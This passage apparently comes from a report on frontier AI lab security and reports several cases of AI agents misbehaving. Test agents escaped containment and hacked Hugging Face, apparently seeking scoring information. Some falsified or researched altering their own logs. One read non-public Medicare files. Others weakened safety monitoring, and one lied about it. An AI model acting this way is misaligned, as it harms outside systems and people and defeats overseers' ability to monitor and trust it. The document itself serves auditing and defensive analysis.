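Distillation gives the copier less than theft would. A distilled model tends to be weaker than the original, especially on tasks that the questions didn't cover, and the answers reveal little about how the lab trained its model. Distillation also works only on models that the copier can use, so a lab that keeps its best model for internal research doesn't expose it through customer accounts, though staff could still leak it. For a lab that sells its best model to the public, distillation may well be the larger leak, because it happens all the time and requires no skill in espionage.

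Many people would object to calling this espionage, since the customer pays for the answers and the lab sells them willingly. Companies have always bought their rivals' products to study them, and US trade secret law expressly permits this kind of reverse engineering. The labs themselves trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so it sounds a little hypocritical when they complain that others are learning from their outputs without permission. Most labs forbid customers to train competing models, but breaking a supplier's terms is normally a matter for civil courts, not counterintelligence. And if labs could forbid anyone to learn from their models, a few companies could keep out competitors everywhere, not just in China.

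This argument is convincing for a company that opens an account in its own name and asks a lot of questions. It is much less convincing if the company invents thousands of customers to get around a ban, because the false names, which matter more than the number of queries, show that it knew the lab would refuse to sell.

Even then, "state espionage" may be the wrong term. The six companies in the agencies' warning have obvious commercial reasons to copy a better model, and a court wouldn't infer that a government directed them merely because it stood to benefit. Ding's espionage conviction failed on much the same point. The lab's defence is much the same whoever gave the order, because it depends on knowing who its customers are.

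## Incident response: detecting, containing and reporting a breach

Some attacks will get past a lab's controls, physical security and vetting, so an auditor also has to find out how the lab would respond. Incident response is the work of noticing a breach, stopping it, repairing the damage and telling the people it affects. Security teams divide it into stages, although several usually overlap.

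| Stage | What the lab does | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Decides in advance who acts and with which tools | The plan, the date of the last rehearsal, contacts in government and at suppliers |
| Detection | Notices the breach and works out what it is | Which systems keep logs and for how long; how long past breaches went unnoticed |
| Containment | Stops the intruder from getting further | The names of people who may shut systems down, and proof that they can do it at night |
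| Removal | Closes the way in and clears out whatever the intruder left | Lists of changed passwords and rebuilt machines |
| Recovery | Brings systems back into use | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence |
| Notification | Tells victims, authorities and sometimes the public | When the lab learned of each incident and when it told each party |
| Review | Finds the causes and fixes them | The findings, and a check that the fixes exist |

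A lab can have good documents for every item the auditor checks and still respond slowly. The auditor can learn more by opening a honeypot file at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing each step of the response. Suppose someone looks at the alert after ten minutes, then takes four hours to find a person authorized to shut the system down, and the shutdown takes five minutes. The lab should then give its night staff the authority to shut the system down, because a better alarm would save at most ten minutes.

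### What is different at an AI lab

Nobody can recall stolen weights, so containment is worth much less once the whole file has left. The lab therefore has to set its response time and its outbound data limit together. The 2-terabyte model from the earlier example is 125 gigabytes when compressed 16-fold. If staff need an hour to cut the connection, the limit has to be below about 280 megabits per second, or 44 if the thief can compress the model 100-fold. These figures assume the alarm goes off as soon as the copying starts.

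Stopping a training run is expensive, which tempts staff to wait for more evidence. In an invented example, a run uses 100,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each, so a six-hour pause wastes $1.2 million. If the pause would prevent a theft that costs the lab $500 million, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft is above 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. The person on call will see the cost of the pause much more clearly than the cost of the theft, so the lab should set the threshold for pausing in advance and promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm.

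The intruder may also be one of the lab's own AI agents. Responders used to human hackers may relax when they trace strange activity to an internal test.

### OpenAI's forum breach in 2023

Early in 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data, and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. How long OpenAI took to notice the intruder is not public.

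OpenAI's belief about the intruder is the weak part of this reasoning, because intelligence services often hide behind apparently private hackers and a company has few ways to rule that out on its own. The FBI might have known more. An auditor could have asked what evidence OpenAI had for its belief, and whether its plan specified who decides when to call the authorities.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

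In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the test was scored.

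OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
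- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared software service, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Someone in the company had seen it six weeks earlier, so the failure was in passing on a warning, not in detection. An auditor could have looked for this failure by asking research teams, as well as security staff, what odd behaviour they had seen lately and whom they had told.

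The decision of 27 June is harder to defend. The scanning may have seemed less serious once the responders traced it to OpenAI's own test, but they had also found that the agents were using a shared service to move around the network. Stopping one test would have been far less disruptive than stopping a training run.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July would have been a reasonable response to a human hacker, but rebuilding a server doesn't remove what a model has learned. Some of the agents used a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board existed, and they soon found another way to build a message board. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secrets from the earlier intrusion in the service's storage and used them to regain administrator control. At a lab, removal therefore has to cover the models and any stored data that an agent can read.

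### Who noticed first

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders followed an internal alarm to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies matched their evidence the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

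Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible after reading the notice of 16 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Their account could date the discovery a few days earlier than OpenAI's does. In both accounts, the victim noticed the attack first and had already called the FBI when OpenAI contacted it.

OpenAI then contained its agents in steps. On 20 July it blocked the hacking test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the model family involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. With an up-to-date inventory of model copies, which a lab needs anyway to guard against theft, OpenAI would probably have found that version sooner.

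When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. An AI lab can run its own models without the public safeguards, but it should be reluctant to use a model to investigate an incident that the same model may have caused.

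### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read its agents' reasoning and actions in more of its research. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. If this rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would have been expected to pause the test unless they could establish that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also defining who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

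OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this claim. An auditor would learn more by staging an incident that the monitors' designers haven't seen.

Before the incident, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring mainly for internal coding rather than for research tests. An auditor could have found the gap in May by asking which agents nobody was monitoring. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". He had a grievance against OpenAI, but his criticism seems fair.

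Logs are useful only if the AI agents they record can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to alter or delete their own records. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained falsified passages, all of them small. An auditor should therefore check that a separate system records what agents do and that the agents can't write to it.

The investigation had a narrow scope. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators also didn't assess OpenAI's response or repairs, so the account of how it responded comes mostly from the company itself. According to The Decoder, METR wants labs to log all such incidents and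 have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

### The Medicare portal and other late notices

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September.

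OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the victim. The first delay shows why auditors ask how long a lab keeps its logs. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' logs after 30 days, the review would probably have missed the breach.

The second delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal information or passwords, but the flaw was still there when the agency checked in September, and only the agency could repair it. OpenAI also sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The government was slow as well. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard nothing until nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both OpenAI's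 delay and its choice of inbox when he revealed the breach on 24 September. An auditor could have asked OpenAI for its contacts at foreign cyber agencies and called a few of them.

OpenAI's agents had also been active on a German-language coding wiki since mid-May and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. According to Nolan (2026), employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI said the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" and called for standards on when labs should share such cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Similarity to earlier incidents is a poor reason to withhold a warning from the wiki's owners, even if it may be a fair reason not to publish another study of model behaviour.

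| Incident | Breach | Lab noticed | Lab told the victim | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | OpenAI was the victim | July 2024, from the press |
| German wiki | From mid-May 2026 | Weeks before the press report | Not known | September 2026, from the press |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
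| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |

In all four cases, someone other than OpenAI told the public first. These cases somewhat overstate the problem, because those that a lab announces itself get less news coverage. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June.

On 20 October OpenAI described two newer cases, also covered by ABC News, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. An auditor can test for this by switching off a monitor and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

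According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the contractor Irregular ran the misconfigured tests that let Anthropic's models into outside companies' systems, and a social network company blamed Irregular for its own incident. A testing firm can make the same mistake at several labs, so each contract should require the firm to warn all its clients as soon as it finds a fault at one of them.

### What labs have to report

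Most of the ways labs manage risk are still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026, but California and the European Union now require labs to report some incidents.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers four kinds of event:

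- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

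The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any of the four events | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
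| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that the model was involved |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

### Weights copied, no harm yet

If a lab discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model, SB 53 doesn't require the lab to report the theft until it has led to death or injury, when a warning would be much less useful. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would close this gap by counting the theft of weights as a critical safety incident in itself.

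A lab that has signed the EU code would have to report the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days. A lab that hasn't signed could argue that it owes no report yet, because the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. Regulators could answer that the theft of a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to property.

If the lab's shares trade on an American exchange, securities rules from 2023 also give it four business days to disclose a cyber incident publicly once it decides that the incident matters to investors. The theft of its best model surely would matter to them. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

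Agent incidents fit these rules even less well. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face incident, so most of SB 53's list doesn't apply. The item on deception might apply, since agents tried to falsify their own records, but OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test and didn't show a higher catastrophic risk. The EU code lists cyberattacks alongside the copying of weights, but the AI Act exempts some research on models that aren't yet on the market, and an internal research model led this attack.

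All of these deadlines start when the lab learns of the incident, so poor logs can leave a lab with fewer incidents to report. A regulator could fix this by setting minimum logging standards. Until then, an auditor should treat a long record without reportable incidents as a reason to examine the lab's detection more closely.

### When to tell the public

Publishing early can alert an attacker who is still inside, prompting them to destroy evidence or copy data faster, and describing an unrepaired flaw invites others to exploit it. Early accounts also tend to contain mistakes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected the stated length of the intrusion and the role of outside parties. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies have admitted that incidents went further than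 they first disclosed.

These are good reasons to leave out details, but weak reasons to say nothing. In its first notice, Hugging Face didn't name a culprit or explain how to repeat the attack, but it did tell users to change their access tokens. The notice also gave OpenAI a public report to compare with its own evidence a few days later. The danger of warning an intruder ends once the lab has shut them out, which normally takes days or weeks, so it can't explain why OpenAI kept quiet for 15 months after telling its staff about the 2023 breach.

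A lab should tell victims and suppliers first, in confidence, because they can act on the news. OpenAI did this well on 6 July, when it told the maker of the shared software service about a flaw the day after discovering the break-in. The lab can tell the public once the intruder is out, and can hold back the technical details until everyone affected has made repairs.

Theft by a state is the hardest case, because an intelligence agency may want to watch the thieves for months without alerting them. The lab should tell the government immediately and let it help decide when to announce the theft publicly. But the same thieves are probably trying other labs, whose security teams need a confidential warning long before that.

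## What reviews say about the labs' present security

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders but not a state. Two people who knew the results gave the newspaper the ratings, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Anthropic disputed the article's account of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

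News sites in several languages repeated the story within two days, but they all drew on one article, so they don't independently confirm it. They also differ on details. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Zougkalas, 2026) adds that state hackers might reach research data as well as models, although RAND's scale covers only the weights. The summary at the top of Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below level 3, but the body of the article puts them "at or below" it. In Israel, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes reviews conducted at the two companies, which suggests that RAND had inside access, though Anthropic says it didn't.

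Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has looked into security at both companies, was harsher. Rosen told the Financial Times on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

### Why "just below" matters

The report's phrase "just below" SL3 is more worrying than the part about China that made the headlines, because Anthropic had already admitted that it couldn't reliably stop states. RAND's scale has no half-levels, so a lab just below SL3 is at SL2, and a well-organised criminal gang or a single employee might be able to steal its weights.

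The shortfall, at least at Anthropic, may come from how the standards treat insiders. SL3 covers insiders in general, while Anthropic's own similarly named standard, ASL-3, excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can get access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard and still miss SL3. If that is what happened, the company and its reviewers may hardly disagree about the facts.

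A reviewer could also reasonably hesitate between two levels, because someone who is fairly confident about each part of a lab's security can still doubt the whole. In RAND's 2024 study, a crime syndicate or an insider had a meaningful chance of success with 29 of the 38 attack vectors. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a lab handles each of the 29 well enough. If the vectors were independent, the chance that the lab handles all of them would be 0.95^29, or about 23%. At 99% per vector, it would be about 75%. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because a careless team makes several mistakes and weaknesses therefore tend to cluster.

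### How much RAND could tell from outside

The reviews aren't public, so readers can't see what evidence RAND used. A reviewer without inside access can still study a company's own statements, its published incidents and the accounts of former staff. Even AAL-1, the shallowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, includes an organisation chart, written statements and a few interviews. If RAND had less than that, its reviews weren't audits and deserve less confidence than an audit would.

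A review from outside can rate a lab's security too low or too high. RAND couldn't give Anthropic credit for controls that the company keeps secret, but it also couldn't find internal weaknesses, such as a password that six people share. Anthropic's objection is therefore a good reason to treat the rating as uncertain, but not to think the true level is higher. Anthropic could settle the matter by letting RAND or another reviewer inspect its security from inside and publishing the resulting rating.

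The ratings also leave out some of what a state would want. Two days before the article appeared, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten widely used encryption. According to ynet, American officials said that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. But a state that collects encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, would value such a discovery highly. Reaching SL4 for its weights would not necessarily stop a lab from losing a mathematical method, for example to someone who photographs a whiteboard.

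### What Anthropic says about itself

The most detailed statement by any lab is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 14 August and covers February to July. Its appendix on the security of model weights describes protections meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic says these protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several new zero-days in one attack. It also says that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

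This admission is better evidence about security against state attackers than the leaked ratings are. Anthropic knows its own systems, and a company rarely gains by exaggerating its weaknesses, although a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be frank about them. The claim about other developers is weaker, because Anthropic can't inspect their networks.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises its reasons. One is that AI is making attackers more capable faster than defences are maturing. Another is that labs are closing other routes to a model without safeguards, by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. If Anthropic is right, labs that succeed against distillation will need to protect their weights better.

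Even an honest company can report only the faults it knows about. Between May 2025 and April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's data-labelling contractors ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it published a risk report in February 2026, and had to correct one of the report's risk ratings that August. The gap concerned misuse rather than theft, and a later review of the stored conversations found no worrying misuse. But an unnoticed gap in the protection of the model weights would make a self-assessment wrong in the same way.

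Outside reviewers have examined only part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, looked at the risk that Anthropic's models act against the company's intentions. The three, who work with METR, call their review relatively lightweight. Their only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. The section they reviewed has less than a page on weight security, and the main appendix on the subject was outside their scope, so their review provides almost no evidence about theft.

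Reviewers with better access have found more. According to the blog commentary, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test didn't cover the model weights either, but it is the closest thing to a real audit in the public evidence about Anthropic.

### What staff and outsiders found at OpenAI

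*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the first half of 2026, points out that OpenAI has published less detail than Anthropic about how it protects its weights. Much of the public evidence about OpenAI's security therefore comes from its employees and from people who broke in.

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. These details come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The evidence is strong because reporters saw the messages and the July attack bore out the warning. But it concerns test monitoring and doesn't show how hard it would be to copy the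 models' weights.

The same article reports that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, and the company at first dismissed them. OpenAI now says it acts promptly on such reports. I worry more about a lab that dismisses warnings than about one that has flaws, since every large company has them.

The Hacktron break-in in September is easier to place on RAND's scale. It was part of a bug-hunting programme, so OpenAI had invited such attempts (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). The team of three, using a commercial AI model, was much smaller than the ten specialists in RAND's OC3 class, but it still reached private code. OpenAI's outer defences therefore failed against attackers whom an SL3 lab should probably stop. But the team didn't report taking any weights, which may sit behind further layers of defence. The public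 also hears about the teams that get in but not those that give up, so one success is weak evidence of how often such attacks work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also accidentally let their own models out of containment. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) calls such mistakes avoidable, but the two cases differ. OpenAI's agents found a zero-day in the environment that was supposed to contain them, which makes its case the more troubling sign of what a skilled attacker could do. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. Checking the connection before the test started could have prevented that, so Anthropic's case is the more troubling sign about everyday care.

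### What the labs have promised

Labs' written commitments show which attackers they are trying to stop, which is a different matter from whether they succeed. The commitments also depend on what each company considers dangerous. Take a model that is superb at breaking into computers and ordinary at everything else:

- At Anthropic, hacking ability isn't one of the four threats in the company's scaling policy, so no threshold in the policy would require stronger security. (Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, but it chose to do so.)
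- At OpenAI, the model could count as having "Critical" capability. The company's Preparedness Framework then requires extra security during development, even if OpenAI never releases the model.
- Google would recommend a level below SL3.

OpenAI's rule has already applied to one model, Astra. In August the company slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and in September it rated the model's hacking ability critical. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found OpenAI's description of the additional security vague or missing, so outsiders can't easily tell what changed as a result.

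Meta and xAI have made fewer promises that anyone could check. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company to decide how much is enough. Theft isn't a concern for the models whose weights Meta gives away. In its August 2025 framework, xAI names an attacker, a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state.

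The table leaves out ordinary certificates such as SOC 2, because they don't rate a lab against a particular attacker.

| Lab | Commitment | Target attacker | Outside check | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 security for its most capable models | Criminals, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state campaigns | Reviews by RAND without inside access; METR's test of agent monitoring | Leaked rating at or just below SL3; some of METR's findings |
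| OpenAI | Stronger security at "High" and "Critical" capability | No class named | Reviews reported in December; Hacktron's break-in; an investigation of the Hugging Face incident | Leaked rating at or just below SL3; accounts of the break-in and the incident |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's levels as goals, up to SL4 for the most capable models | Depends on the level, up to standard state operations | None known | None known |
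| Meta | Protection as far as feasible and practicable (2025) | No class named | None known | None known |
| xAI | Security against theft of its critical model information (2025) | Motivated thieves without state backing | None known | None known |

The blanks in the lower rows don't mean that those labs are less secure. Google has dealt with state hackers since at least 2009, when intruders operating from China broke into its network, and it may well be more secure than the two companies with leaked ratings. But nobody outside Google has published evidence to show this. Ranking the labs by the amount of bad news about them would penalize the two that have had the most scrutiny.

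The essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company promised in its own security standard to withstand corporate spies, but keeps its model weights in data centres owned by other large technology companies, whose senior staff could probably get at them. The argument rests on public documents and depends on whether such staff count as corporate spies, whom the standard covers, or as sophisticated insiders, whom it doesn't. An auditor would have to ask Anthropic which it meant, and then test what a cloud company's administrator can reach.

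The labs' written policies also score poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies against 65 criteria in December 2025 and gave them between 8% and 35%. These scores cover the management of severe risks in general and reveal little about physical or network security. A lab that ignored its own precise policy could score higher than a lab with excellent security and a vague policy.

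### Models that never reach the public

Most of these commitments, and most outside attention, concern models that customers can use, but a lab's most capable model may be one that outsiders have never seen. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was heavily using a model it had no plans to release, "Model 2", for coding and other internal work. Axios reports that the company saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks.

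*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that labs should protect their unreleased models better than their public ones, with defences that can withstand at least OC4, the standard operations of leading state agencies. For testing, labs also keep versions of their models without any safeguards, and for research, they keep versions deliberately trained to deceive or misbehave. A thief who took one of these wouldn't need to remove the refusals.

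OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models covers internal models in principle, but it applies only if someone has tested the model or forecast that it will reach the threshold. A research team might strip the safeguards from a public model, use it for a month and never send it for evaluation. The essay therefore recommends that labs keep a full inventory and automatically sort every internal model by risk. This seems right, and it is cheap compared with new buildings. An auditor could then easily ask for a list of every model that is more capable or less restricted than the public one, with the date of its risk assessment.

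### Why the estimates differ

Outsiders have been estimating the labs' security for several years, using different evidence each time. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that researchers from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. The newspaper called the security at some of them "pitiful". To protect their sources, the researchers didn't say which lab had which problems, so the finding can't be attributed to any one company.

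A 2025 report concluded that neither the labs nor existing data centres could prevent a state from stealing model weights, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Gladstone AI also produced this report, so the two findings are less independent than they look. In the first half of 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3. Rosen and the reviews reported in December put OpenAI and Anthropic at that level or a little lower.

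All of these sources agree that the labs they examined could not reliably stop a capable state. Anthropic, which has the best access to its own systems and the most to lose by admitting this, agrees too, so the conclusion is about as well supported as any in this field, at least for Anthropic. The sources disagree about SL3, for three reasons.

People who agree on the facts can still rate a lab's security differently, probably mostly because they define RAND's security levels (SLs) differently. Some go by the list of controls for each level. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on employees' devices, which RAND lists at SL4, and it limits outgoing data, although in the network rather than in hardware as SL4 requires. Others go by outcomes, such as whether a trusted engineer could steal the weights, and they may rate Anthropic no higher than SL2.

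The later ratings could be lower even if nobody became more careless and the earlier estimate was right. AI tools for attackers improved a great deal between the spring and December of 2026, so a lab that changed nothing could have slipped from SL3 to just below it.

Differences in access explain less of the disagreement between the public estimates than Anthropic's reply suggests, because none of the estimates seems to be based on a full inspection inside a lab. Better access would make any of them more reliable, but it can't explain why one outsider's estimate is slightly higher than another's.

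### Does "vulnerable" mean stolen?

A state could probably steal the weights from a lab that fails SL4. Whether one has done so also depends on how often states try, which the security reviews don't measure. Suppose a capable state has a 70% chance of success against a lab at SL3. The chance of a theft in a given year is then 7% if the chance of a serious attempt that year is 10%, and 56% if the chance of an attempt is 80%. Two people could accept the same rating and still disagree widely about the likelihood of theft, because one thinks China has already decided to take the weights and the other thinks China can get most of what it wants through distillation.

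Even a successful intrusion may not reach the weights. The contractors who obtained an Anthropic key in 2026 had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it. They were able to use the model but did not get a copy of it.

Reaching SL4 in 2027 would not show that a lab's weights are safe, because someone may have copied them in 2025. Later security improvements can't recover a stolen copy, though the copy will matter less as better models replace the one it came from.

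Finding out whether a theft has happened takes a different kind of investigation from rating a lab's defences. Investigators would need deep access to the lab and logs that go back several years. They would check the logs for outgoing transfers that the company can't explain, look for accounts and programs that nobody recognises, and ask intelligence agencies whether the model has turned up abroad.

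## The argument that the highest security needs a government

No lab that outsiders have examined can reliably stop a capable state, and SL5 means stopping most of the operations such a state cares about most. Many people who work on this problem doubt that a company can get there alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that labs might need support from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at SL4 and SL5. The argument goes like this:

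1. Top-priority state operations differ in kind from crime.
2. Stopping them takes things a company can't buy: secret intelligence on attackers, clearance investigations, classified shielding rules, testers as good as a state's own hackers, and the power to punish or deter.
3. SL5 slows a lab down, so no lab will adopt it alone while its rivals don't.
4. A state therefore has to supply the means and bind the competitors.

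### Are states just richer criminals?

RAND defines its classes of attacker mostly by people, time and money, which suggests that the classes differ in degree. A top-priority state operation has a thousand times the budget of a crime syndicate. If that were the only difference, a rich company could defend itself by spending more.

States have powers that a criminal gang can't buy. A state can order its own companies to hand over the software flaws they find, open parcels at its border, and threaten an engineer's parents with prison. It can bring its spies home, out of reach of foreign courts. It also doesn't need to make a profit, so it may spend a billion dollars just to sabotage a rival's model.

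RAND's 2024 scores are consistent with this. RAND scored states far above crime syndicates at getting an agent hired, but only slightly above them at finding and using individual zero-days. AI tools are probably narrowing the gap in hacking further.

The premise therefore holds for attacks through people and hardware, but is doubtful for hacking. Some state operations are also ordinary crimes, such as North Korean hackers stealing money for their government.

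### What a company can't buy

| What a state can supply | The closest thing a company can get | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secret intelligence on attackers | Commercial threat reports and its own logs | Warning of a plan before anyone carries it out |
| Clearance investigations | Checks of public and commercial records | Secret records of foreign spies and their contacts |
| Shielding rules | Specialist builders and public specifications | Some technical limits, and official approval |
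| Testers with a state's abilities | A long test by a strong commercial team | The secret methods that spies use now |
| Power to punish and deter | Lawsuits and closed accounts | Arrests, sanctions and retaliation |

A lab can study an attack on its own network, but it can't gather intelligence by listening to a foreign agency's phone calls. Mitch and colleagues argue that governments can help most with big questions, such as whether a state is targeting the leading models and how hard it is trying. The answers should determine how much a lab spends on security.

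The help companies get now often falls short of this. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Some complained that companies have to deal with too many agencies and can't act on much of what they receive. One industry expert said agencies send too much technical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives.

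The intelligence agencies' September warning about Chinese distillation is a public example of government help. They described the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The warning may have helped smaller companies, but the big labs could already see suspicious queries in their own logs. A private warning that a foreign intelligence officer had twice met one of its engineers would help a lab far more.

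Agencies have two main ways to pass on such a message. They can give clearances to a few lab employees, who need a SCIF to read the material and can't share it with most of their colleagues. Or they can write a "tearline", a summary that leaves out the secret sources. More people can read a tearline, but it may omit details the lab needs to check it.

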